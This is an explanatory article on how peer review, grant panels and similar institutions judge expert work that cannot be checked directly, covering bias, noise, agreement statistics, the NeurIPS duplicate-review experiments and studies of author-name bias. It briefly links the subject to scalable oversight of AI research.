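# How human institutions certify expert work that cannot be checked: peer review, grant panels, courts, licensing, ratings and judged competitions

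## Judging work that has no answer key, and how to tell whether the judges are any good

Anyone can check that 17 times 24 is 408, but a proposal to spend five years developing a new kind of battery has no answer key. Reviewers must score it before the work begins, and its worth may not become clear for twenty years, if ever. Much expert work is similarly hard to check, and societies have built institutions to certify it. Journals send papers to referees, funding agencies convene panels, appeal courts review the decisions of lower courts, licensing boards decide who may practise medicine, rating agencies grade bonds, and juries score pianists and gymnasts. Everyone else relies on these verdicts, usually without being able to check them.

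*Ground truth* is an independent fact that shows whether a judgment is right or wrong. A judgment about a sum can be checked immediately, one about a bond can be checked when the borrower pays or defaults, and one about a piano recital arguably never can. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of 52 published experiments on peer review, argues that a finished scientific paper can't be checked as readily as a sum. Finishing a study settles whether its authors could carry it out, but not whether the result will hold up, how widely it applies or whether anyone will build on it. Referees seldom rerun the analysis, so they judge by how plausible the argument is and how sound the methods look.

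Artificial intelligence now poses the same difficulty. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and warn that the volume may overwhelm human reviewers long before the content becomes too hard for experts to follow. Code either runs or fails. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks like this from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies, on which reasonable experts may differ. They expect AI systems to do more and more of the research into making AI safe, and they compare the people overseeing it to a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant. Methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check are called *scalable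 oversight*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, propose testing these methods on tasks where specialists know the answers. Non-specialists supervise the system without expert help, and the specialists mark the outcome afterwards.

### Bias, noise, reliability and validity

Suppose ten reviewers score a proposal from 0 to 10, and it deserves a 6, although in practice nobody knows the right score. If their scores average 7, the reviewers have a bias of one point. *Bias* is error that pushes judgments in one direction, for example in favour of famous authors. The scores will also vary around the average. This variation is *noise*, the differences in judgments of the same work from judge to judge or occasion to occasion. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About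 ‘Noise’*, that the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. With a bias of 1 and noise of 2 (measured as a standard deviation), the average squared error is 5. Removing the bias would reduce it to 4, while halving the noise would reduce it to 2.

If nobody knows that the proposal deserves a 6, nobody can see the bias, but the noise is just as visible because the ten scores still differ. This is why so much research on expert judgment measures agreement, which can be measured without knowing the correct score.

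*Reliability* is the extent to which repeated or independent judgments of the same work agree. People mostly want to know about *validity*, the extent to which a judgment tracks the quality it is meant to measure. Judges can agree and all be wrong. Wide disagreement is more informative, because if ten judges give ten different answers to a question with one right answer, at least nine of them are wrong.

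### Four tests for judges

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) point out in *When zero may not be zero* that neither grant review nor journal review has an accepted gold standard. Researchers have found four ways to test judges without one.

The simplest test is to have the same work judged twice. Any difference between two verdicts from the same judge is that judge's own inconsistency, while verdicts from different judges also reflect disagreement between them. Kahneman recommends a version he calls a noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to several employees who are supposed to be interchangeable. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, and the audit found a difference of about 55 percent. The audit doesn't require anyone to know the correct premium, but for the same reason it can't measure validity, and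 underwriters who all charged double the correct premium would pass.

Keeping the work "the same" is also hard. Boudreau notes that when a paper goes back to a journal some years after publication, the field has changed. A panel that researchers assemble for a study has no money to award, so it may not read proposals the way a real panel does. Comparing several reviewers within a single live round avoids most of these problems.

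Another approach is to change one feature of the work and keep the rest the same. Researchers randomly assign judges to read the same manuscript under either a famous name or an unknown one. With enough judges, differences in temper and expertise even out between the groups, so any remaining gap in average scores comes from the name. With only a dozen judges per group, a few harsh ones in the same group can produce a gap by themselves. The method also works for other features, such as whether the results confirm the hypothesis. It is the best way to detect bias, but it finds only the biases that researchers think to test for.

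A gap between groups of judges does not show which group came closer to the truth. A name also gives reviewers hints about training, equipment and earlier work, and Boudreau argues that reviewers who cannot observe quality directly may rationally use these hints to predict it. Whether they should depends on what the review is for. A funder betting on a laboratory may want the hints, but a journal that has promised to judge the manuscript on its merits should not use them.

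A *planted-error test* inserts known faults into a work and counts how many the judges find. The count includes only the faults that referees write down, so it is a lower bound on what they noticed; a referee who has already found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the rest. A referee who objects to everything will score well unless some judges also receive a clean copy, and Boudreau regrets that one well-known experiment of this kind did not vary the number of errors. The planted faults are also of kinds people already know, such as a miscalculated statistic or a missing control group. Catching these is a useful skill, but it may have little to do with recognising an important new idea.

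The remaining test is to wait for a later outcome, such as whether a bond defaults or a licensed doctor harms patients. This is the only one of these tests that bears directly on whether judges recognised the quality they were looking for, but it is slow and has three other problems. First, outcomes are known mostly for work that the judges accepted. A lender learns which of its borrowers repaid, but almost never what became of the applicants it turned away. Second, the verdict can help to bring about the outcome, since a funded project produces more papers partly because it has funds. Third, the outcome used in research is usually a stand-in, such as a citation count, which critics cited by Erosheva and colleagues regard as a poor guide to novelty and rigour.

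### Putting a number on agreement

Raw percentages of agreement overstate how consistent judges are, because some agreement would occur by chance. Suppose two judges each accept 20 of 100 works, and 10 works appear on both lists. They disagree on 20 works, 10 accepted only by the first judge and 10 only by the second, so they agree on 80. If each had picked 20 works at random, the probability that the first accepts a given work and the second rejects it would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability of the reverse would be the same. On average, they would disagree on 32 works and agree on 68.

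*Kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would give. One form of it, in Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, is one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to chance disagreement:

kappa = 1 − 20/32 = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. These two judges disagree about five-eighths as often as they would if they picked at random. Statisticians define chance in several ways. In Cohen's kappa, which is used here, chance means that each judge picks at random but keeps their own acceptance rate.

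The correction for chance matters most when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Suppose the two judges now accept only 5 works each, with 1 in common. They agree on 92 of the 100 works and disagree on 8, but chance alone would produce an average of only 9.5 disagreements, so kappa is 0.16.

For scores on a scale, researchers mostly use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the works and not between the judges. It runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all):

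ICC = variance between works / (variance between works + variance between judges of the same work)

If the variance between works is 1 and the variance between judges of the same work is 4, the ICC is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Erosheva and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb from psychological testing, in which an ICC below 0.4 is poor, 0.4 to 0.59 is fair, 0.6 to 0.74 is good and 0.75 or more is excellent. They advise using it with discretion.

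One reason for caution is that the ICC, like kappa, depends on the works as much as on the judges. If we remove the weak proposals from the example, so that the variance between works drops from 1 to 0.25, the ICC drops from 0.2 to about 0.06, even though the judges have not got any worse. This fall in measured agreement when researchers compare only works of similar quality is called *range restriction*. In reviewers' scores for 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Erosheva and colleagues found an ICC of 0.34 across the full range, but an estimate of exactly zero when they kept less than the best-scored 69%. They selected the best proposals using the same scores they were analysing, which makes the drop steeper than selecting by true quality would. Range restriction is still a problem in practice, because funders protect the privacy of failed applicants and researchers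 often see only the winners.

### What more judges can do

If one judge is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to ask several and take the average. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. Where a single judge has reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging leaves the real differences between works unchanged and divides the variance of the judges' scatter by k. In the example with r = 0.2, three judges cut that variance from 4 to 4/3, and reliability rises to 1/(1 + 4/3) = 0.43. Ten judges give 0.71. Each further judge adds less, and reaching 0.9 would take 36, more than any journal could find for a paper. The formula also explains why published figures can look contradictory. The NIH's 0.34 is for a single reviewer, and the same data give 0.61 for an average of three, so an ICC means little unless the reader knows how many judges'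 scores were averaged.

Reliability also limits how much we can learn from one score. In classical test theory, it equals the squared correlation between the scores and the "true" score, the average a work would get from an endless supply of such judges. At a reliability of 0.2, one judge's scores correlate with that average at about 0.45, and the average scores of a ten-judge panel correlate with it at about 0.85.

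All of this assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so that one judge's undue harshness tends to cancel another's undue generosity. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the judges share, however many judges there are. The ICC doesn't reveal a shared error either, because if every judge marks down the same works for the same bad reason, the calculation counts the result as a real difference between works.

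### Harmless disagreement and worthless agreement

A cardiologist and a statistician might review the same proposal for a trial of a heart drug. The cardiologist gives it 9 out of 10 because the question matters and the drug is promising. The statistician gives it 3 because the trial has too few patients to answer the question. Their agreement is very low by any of the measures above, but each is right about a different part of the proposal. A funder could get much better agreement by hiring two cardiologists, but would then pay for a trial that is too small. Boudreau expects this sort of disagreement to be most common at the edge of current knowledge, where small differences in training lead specialists to notice different things. Kahneman, who wants to reduce noise, defines it as *unwanted* variability and does not want people with different expertise to make identical judgments.

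No one can tell the harmless kind from the harmful using the numbers alone. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which five obstetricians read the same 20 traces of fetal heart rate. Four of them call between 6 and 9 of the traces abnormal, and the fifth calls 12 abnormal. Leaving the fifth out raises kappa from 0.45 to 0.75, so a hospital that cared only about agreement would exclude that obstetrician. But the fifth may be overcautious, or may be the only one who spots babies in trouble. Finding out would require an independent record of how the babies fared.

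Agreement can be just as misleading. In the earlier example of two judges and 100 works, suppose exactly 20 come from famous universities. Both judges believe that good research comes only from such places, and both accept those 20 without reading far. They never disagree, so kappa is 1. A third judge who shared their belief would accept the same 20. Moving the famous names onto 20 other manuscripts would reveal the bias, because the judges would accept those instead.

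## The NeurIPS experiments: the same papers before two committees

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, sent about a tenth of their submissions to two separate committees and compared the decisions. Conferences in machine learning have much the same role as journals in other fields. Researchers submit finished papers, referees review them, and employers count the accepted ones when judging a researcher's record.

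### How a large conference decides

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the 2021 process as program chairs and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The conference received 9,122 papers without authors' names. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers read them, and nearly every paper got at least three reviews. Each reviewer wrote comments and gave a score from 1 (trivial or wrong) to 10 (a seminal paper), with the acceptance threshold between 5 and 6. Authors had a week to answer the criticisms before the reviewers discussed the paper.

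An area chair then weighed the reviews, the response and the discussion, and recommended either rejection or one of three grades of acceptance (poster, spotlight or oral presentation). Senior area chairs compared decisions across area chairs, and the four program chairs made the final decisions. They accepted 25.6% of submissions, 2,019 as posters, 260 as spotlights and 55 as oral presentations.

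Area chairs do more than average reviewers' scores. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) says that the program chairs often accepted papers that area chairs had fought for against the reviewers, and rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair found a serious fault. The program chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* says that for 2026, area chairs were to tell authors before the response period which criticisms would decide the outcome.

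### A tenth of the papers, reviewed twice

The 2014 program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, ran the first experiment and reported it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions for two committees to review. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the right expertise. Before the results came in, Lawrence guessed that the committees would disagree on 20% of the papers and Cortes guessed 25%. The median forecast on a public prediction site was around 30%. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%.

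In 2021 Beygelzimer and colleagues again duplicated a random 10% of submissions. For each paper they recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and divided them at random between the two copies. The two area chairs reported to different senior area chairs, and nobody invited to review one copy could later review the other. The committees did not know about the experiment, and the organisers hid the copies by giving them the identification numbers of withdrawn abstracts. Just before releasing the reviews, the organisers told authors whose papers were duplicated about the experiment and instructed them to answer each set independently and tell no one. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw.

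| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.35 |

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average. If each had picked that share at random, the probability of a split decision on a given paper would have been 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. They actually split on 23.0%:

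kappa = 1 − 23.0/35.1 ≈ 0.35

So two committees of experts disagreed about two-thirds as often as two committees drawing lots.

In 2021 the two committees made 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 of those cases (50.6%) the other committee rejected the paper. If the committees had chosen at random, that figure would have been 77%. The actual figure in 2014 was 49%, but it is very uncertain because so few papers were accepted. Cortes and Lawrence put the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%. Rejections were more consistent, since in 2021 the other committee accepted only 14.9% of the papers that one had rejected. The committees agreed on 77% of all papers but only about half of the accepted ones because both turned down most of the weak submissions.

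The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues kept these in the analysis because authors tend to withdraw after bad reviews, and dropping them would have removed many clear rejections. But each withdrawal removed the paper from both committees, so all 118 count as agreement even though neither committee made a final decision on them. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%, and kappa falls to about 0.31.

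The authors' behaviour may also have affected the results. Some told the organisers that they would write a detailed response only for the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented only on that copy. Only two of those 50 were accepted, so ignoring one copy completely can explain very few of the 203 splits. Half-hearted responses may explain more. The acceptance rate per committee was lower for the duplicated papers (22.7%) than for the rest of the conference (25.8%).

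Many of the splits were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one they would be content to see move up or down a grade. We could count a rejection by one committee and a poster acceptance by the other as agreement if the poster's area chair was willing to drop it, or if the rejection could move up and the poster did not deserve a spotlight. Disagreement would then fall to 16.0%. That figure is not comparable with the 35.1%, because committees picking at random would also disagree less often under the looser rule.

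After the decisions, the organisers showed the chairs of the split papers what the other committee had written, and got responses about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. Some splits involved more than taste or generosity, because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

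### A higher bar makes the choice more arbitrary

The 2021 results suggest that accepting only the papers that seem clearly excellent would make decisions less consistent. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. Picking at random would have given an overlap of about 1. Of the 25 papers that one committee made spotlights, the other rejected 13.

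The area chairs' notes on which decisions could move up or down also show what would have happened with a slightly higher or lower bar.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Kappa | Accepted papers that the other committee would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 0.08 | 89% |
| All except posters that chairs were willing to drop | 16.0% | 0.25 | 63% |
| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 0.35 | 51% |
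| Also rejections that chairs were willing to raise | 34.4% | 0.35 | 43% |

The fall from 0.35 to 0.25 is surprising because it comes from dropping the posters that chairs were least sure about. Range restriction probably explains it. Many papers are poor or middling and few are outstanding, so as the bar rises, most of the papers above it lie closer to it. The choice of orals and spotlights also depends on how widely a paper will interest the audience, which is partly a matter of taste, and the numbers are small. Still, Beygelzimer and colleagues advise future chairs to think hard before making the conference more selective, though they note that accepting more papers would not make it much more consistent.

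### Has growth made review noisier?

The two experiments gave nearly the same results, although NeurIPS submissions increased more than fivefold between them. This does not support researchers' common complaint that reviewing has got worse as conferences have grown, but the 2014 experiment was small and could have missed a moderate change. Submissions have kept growing since the second experiment. NeurIPS received 21,575 papers in 2025, and its chairs wrote that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced reviewers and area chairs. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, received 24,661 papers in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

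Duplicating hundreds of reviews takes a lot of work, so Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated the disagreement from public scores instead. The data cover 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a third large conference in the field. Huang first separated the variation in scores between papers from the variation among reviewers of the same paper, then used a second model to estimate the probability of acceptance for a given set of scores. In simulations with two committees for every paper, the committees reached different decisions on 20% to 25% of papers, depending on the year.

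Huang tested the method on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers. With four reviewers per paper, the usual number that year, the simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers and the real ones on 26.6%, so the simulation somewhat understates disagreement. One possible reason is that it treats the area chair as a fixed rule. Letting the simulated decisions vary at random raised disagreement to 25.7%.

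For committees of two reviewers, Huang's estimate rises by 0.62 percentage points a year. But the share of ICLR papers that authors withdrew before a decision also rose, from none in the 2017 data to 25.3% in 2025. These are mostly weak papers that any two committees would reject, so without them a larger share of the remaining papers are close calls. When Huang included the withdrawn papers, the rise fell to 0.21 points a year, too little to distinguish from zero. ICLR also moved from three reviewers per paper to four in 2021, which reduced the noise in its decisions. The estimate shows no clear trend when it uses each year's actual number of reviewers.

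A steady rate of split decisions is weak evidence that reviewers are as reliable as before, because even a large change in reliability changes the rate only a little. In Huang's simulation, making the 2021 reviewers roughly twice as noisy raised disagreement only from 21.9% to 25.6%. The estimated share of variation in scores that comes from differences between papers shows no significant trend either, but the years are hard to compare because ICLR changed its rating scale three times during the period.

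### Scores and later citations

The duplicated reviews show how often committees agree, but not whether they pick the right papers. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with how often other researchers had cited the submissions. They used the logarithm of the citation counts so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate the result.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

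"Good" overstates the result, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citation impact. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The zero correlation for accepted papers, however, may understate the reviewers' ability to judge quality. Accepted papers' scores cover only the upper part of the scale, and a paper accepted despite a low score may have had some other merit that the area chair recognised. Cortes and Lawrence also acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

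The reviewers also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, and these ratings predicted the citations of accepted papers better than the quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and later attracts readers. Reviewers' answers to a separate question, about whether the paper might have a major impact, were less predictive (0.16).

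Cortes and Lawrence warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. Reviewers will make mistakes whatever the procedure, and some variation may be better than making the same mistake every time, which would permanently exclude one kind of paper. A paper rejected by bad luck can at least be resubmitted elsewhere. Of the 680 rejected papers they traced, 427 later appeared in other venues, many of them prestigious.

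### Journal referees agree no better

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of agreement among referees, covering 19,443 manuscripts and conference abstracts. Agreement averaged 0.34 in the studies that reported intraclass correlations or ordinary correlations (which Bornmann and colleagues squared), and 0.17 in those that reported kappa.

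The true figures may be lower. Studies with more manuscripts found less agreement, with an expected reliability of 0.40 for 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies tend to be published only when they find high agreement. Giving large studies more weight produced an average of 0.23. The researchers found no difference between disciplines, although one might expect natural scientists to share firmer standards than social scientists. Hiding the authors' names made no detectable difference either, but only three of the results came from journals that hid them.

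NeurIPS's kappa of 0.35 measures agreement between whole committees, while the journals' 0.17 measures agreement between individual referees, so the higher figure doesn't show that NeurIPS reviewers agree more. In 2021 the average scores of the two committees correlated at 0.586. From this, Huang used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of a single reviewer, and got 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers or 0.32 if it had three. That is about the same as a journal referee. Reviewers at other computer-science conferences do not agree much more. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that in reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

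Cortes and Lawrence's own estimate was higher. After adjusting for some reviewers being harsher than others, they attributed half the variation in individual scores to the papers and half to the reviewers' personal opinions. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average scores of two groups of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75, but the two committees' averages correlated at only 0.55. A likely reason is that members of the same committee influence each other, so their agreement looks more independent than it is. The 2021 data fit this explanation, since reviewers' scores were closer to those of their own committee than to those of the other. The response and discussion stages barely changed the correlation between the two committees' average scores, which was 0.575 beforehand and 0.586 afterwards.

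### Why two committees disagree

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two committees' public reviews of 298 duplicated papers from the 2021 experiment. A language model split the reviews into separate claims, such as "the evaluation omits an important baseline", and matched claims that made the same point. Only 34.3% of reviewers' claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews, counting matches where one version was more detailed, and only 11.9% were restated exactly. General judgments, for example that a paper was incremental, recurred more often than concrete criticisms.

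A typical paper's seven or eight reviewers raised 27 different issues between them, about five each, and 81% of the issues came from a single reviewer. To estimate how many more issues further reviewers would have found, Liu and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If many of the species in a survey turn up only once, there are probably many more that the survey has missed. With m reviewers, f₁ issues that exactly one of them raised and f₂ that exactly two raised, the estimated number of unseen issues is

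(m − 1)/m × f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

Suppose eight reviewers raise 27 issues, 22 of them only once and 3 exactly twice. The formula gives 7/8 × (22 × 21)/(2 × 4), or about 51 unseen issues, for a total of 78. A reviewer who raises five issues covers 6.4% of the total. Across the real papers, Liu and colleagues found that a reviewer also covered 6.4% on average, and a committee of three or four covered 18%.

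The estimate depends heavily on the number of issues that only one reviewer raised, and the language model inflates that number whenever it fails to match two reviewers' comments that make the same point in different words. Missing an issue also may not change a decision, since two committees can reject the same paper for different reasons. At least one committee had accepted most of the 298 papers, so the sample provides little evidence about clear rejections.

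Some of the criticisms were wrong. A language model checked the reviewers' claims about 101 of the papers against the text and found that the text clearly contradicted 18.2% of the concrete claims. However, the model read the final published versions. Nearly nine in ten of the contradicted claims assumed that something was missing, and the authors may have added it after the review. Criticisms made by both committees were no more likely to be right than those made by only one.

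Whether a criticism was correct also made no difference to whether area chairs included it in their written decisions. They included 5.7% of the issues raised by one reviewer and 56.5% of those raised by three or more. A real error that only one reviewer finds is therefore unlikely to appear in the decision.

### A checklist learned from past reviews

If reviewers disagree partly because they notice different things, a shared checklist might help. Liu and colleagues built one from past reviews. They kept only criticisms that a reader could check against the paper itself, removed details such as the names of methods, and grouped similar criticisms into items. Because broad items fit almost any paper and narrow ones rarely recur, they settled on 100 items, the level of detail at which two reviewers of the same paper overlapped most compared with reviewers of different papers. Of a reviewer's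 checkable criticisms, 16.2% fell under an item that another reviewer of the same paper had raised, compared with 6.1% for reviewers of different papers.

A checklist reduces noise because everyone looks at the same things, but it adds bias if it draws attention away from something important that is not on the list. Liu and colleagues measure error against the average score that all eligible reviewers would give a paper without a checklist. For a committee of N reviewers,

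average squared error = variance of one reviewer's score / N + bias²

Adding reviewers reduces noise but not bias, so a checklist helps small committees most. Liu and colleagues tested this on 30 NeurIPS papers, using AI models as simulated reviewers. With N reviewers, the error was 0.82/N without the checklist and about 0.14/N + 0.07 with it. The checklist cut the error from 0.82 to 0.21 for one reviewer and from 0.21 to 0.10 for four, but the advantage disappeared at about ten. On ICLR papers the bias was larger, and five reviewers were enough to do as well without the checklist.

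The simulation favoured the checklist because each simulated reviewer without one had instructions to consider only one area of criticism. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran a small test in which 20 people each ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers. One set was about making neural networks smaller, and the other was about protecting them from inputs designed to fool them. For one of the two sets, each participant also received the checklist, which a language model had filled in for each paper.

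Participants without the checklist put 48% of the pairs of papers in the wrong order, about the same as chance. With it, they got 22% wrong. The test used only six papers, and an order counted as correct if it matched the papers' average scores at NeurIPS. Since the checklist came from NeurIPS reviewers' criticisms of other papers, it may have taught participants to rank papers as those reviewers would, whether or not the reviewers were right.

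## Experiments on what sways referees: famous names, new ideas and the opinions of others

Two NeurIPS committees can reach opposite decisions on the same paper without either being biased. Researchers who look for bias have mostly varied the authors' names, which an editor can easily remove. Boudreau counts about 18 experiments on hiding names, compared with about six on each of the other kinds of change to peer review.

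In *single-blind* review, the referees know who wrote the paper but the authors don't know who the referees are. In *double-blind* review, neither side knows. Sociologists took up double-blind review in the 1950s. According to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, the *American Sociological Review* was the first journal to require it, asking authors to put their names on a detachable cover page. Journals in management, economics and psychology followed from the mid-1970s. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* attributes this partly to studies of referees' bias and partly to pressure from women in the United States.

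### One paper, two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent referees a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. Some publishers show referees only the corresponding author, so the researchers could show some referees Smith's name, others Inoua's and others neither. The paper had not appeared online, so referees couldn't look up who wrote it.

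A journal editor sent 3,299 invitations, and 534 referees returned reports. The main comparison uses the 313 referees whose invitations named no author, because a name in the invitation could have affected who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
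| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

These differences are very large, and they matter because the journal eventually publishes 93% of the papers it sends back for revision after the first round.

Referees could reasonably expect a better paper from Smith. But Smith's name also raised their ratings of things they could see for themselves, such as whether the figures and tables were appropriate. This looks like a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person affects how others judge everything that person does. Huber and colleagues favour that explanation, and doubt that referees were trying to please Smith, who would never learn their names.

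Researchers were also more likely to agree to review the paper when the invitation named Smith: 38.5% of those who replied agreed, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. Referees who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed were milder than those who found out later. Among them, Inoua's disadvantage compared with an anonymous paper was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained. An unknown author may therefore suffer less in ordinary single-blind review than the table suggests. However, the experiment covers only one paper, and few authors are as famous as Smith.

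### Names on real submissions

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested how authors' names affect reviews, using all the papers submitted to a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers in half, and only one half could see the authors' names. Each paper went to two reviewers from each half.

Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) If a reviewer who couldn't see the names had a 40% chance of recommending a paper, a multiplier of 1.63 would raise that chance to 52%, and one of 2.10 to 58%.

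Part of the effect may come from who reviewed which paper. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured top institutions. Tomkins and colleagues point out that some of them may have chosen a paper because they already admired its author's work. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

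Results elsewhere vary. *The present and future of peer review* cites a study of medical conference abstracts in which reviewers who saw names favoured prestigious institutions in English-speaking countries, but another study of abstracts is titled *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. At the *American Economic Review*, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned about 1,500 submissions to single-blind or double-blind review. The journal accepted 14.1% of the single-blind papers and 10.6% of the double-blind ones. According to Boudreau, hiding names made little difference to authors at the top five departments but hurt authors from universities ranked 6 to 50 and from outside the United States more, though the estimates for these groups are imprecise. This pattern is hard to explain if referees simply favour fame.

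### Published papers from invented institutions

The best-known study of prestige is much weaker than these. In 1982, the psychologists Peters and Ceci reported resubmitting 12 published papers by authors from leading departments to the journals that had printed them 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the authors' names with fictitious ones and gave affiliations such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. The other nine papers went through review, and the journals rejected eight, often citing serious methodological flaws. Critics of peer review still rely on the result. Lorig's *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) calls it the classic demonstration that peer review is not especially accurate.

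Peters and Ceci's experiment had no control group. To isolate the effect of prestige, they would have had to resubmit some papers under equally prestigious names. They planned a second experiment, in which they would resubmit rejected papers under famous names, but had to stop after editors found out.

Nine papers is also a small sample, and these journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. If each resubmission had the same 80% chance of rejection, the journals would reject at least eight of the nine 44% of the time, even without prejudice. If earlier acceptance lowered the chance of rejection to 50%, as it was for accepted papers at NeurIPS, that figure would be 2%. So the result could be due to bias or to the original acceptances being partly luck.

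Boudreau adds other explanations. The papers had aged several years since their first submission, and some referees may have suspected a duplicate and recommended rejection without saying so. The invented institutions also didn't resemble even minor universities, which may have made referees doubt the authors' training and resources.

### Does a name help referees judge quality?

If names carry useful information, referees who see them should be better at predicting which work will succeed. Pleskac and colleagues tested this at a conference on judgment and decision making, in an experiment that Boudreau describes. They had 112 reviewers score 530 abstracts, and each abstract went to at least three reviewers who saw the names and three who didn't. When reviewers saw the names, each step up in the coauthors' average seniority raised the score by 0.19 standard deviations, an effect that largely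 disappeared when the names were hidden.

Observers then attended the 108 accepted talks and recorded the audience size, the number of questions and a rating of the talk's quality. Neither set of scores predicted any of these measures. Both sets predicted about equally well which of the 530 abstracts would eventually become published papers. So the names had changed the scores without making them noticeably more accurate. This is only moderate evidence that names are uninformative, because the accepted talks covered a narrow range of scores, and journals that see authors' names may themselves favour senior people.

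The choice of reviewers mattered a great deal. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* reports that fewer than half of the top-rated submissions under one system were also top-rated under the other. Most of this disagreement could be noise, since Pleskac and colleagues found similar instability within each system.

Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a study in which reviewers of the same paper disagreed more when they couldn't see who wrote it. This doesn't show that their judgment got worse, because reviewers can also agree by deferring to the same famous name.

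Double-blind review often fails to hide authors' identities. Referees in Blank's experiment correctly identified the authors in about 46% of cases. The *American Economic Review* later adopted double-blind review, but its publisher announced in 2011 that it would end it. According to Tomkins and colleagues, the publisher's reasons were that authors were hard to keep anonymous and that referees needed to know about conflicts of interest.

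### Close experts and very new ideas

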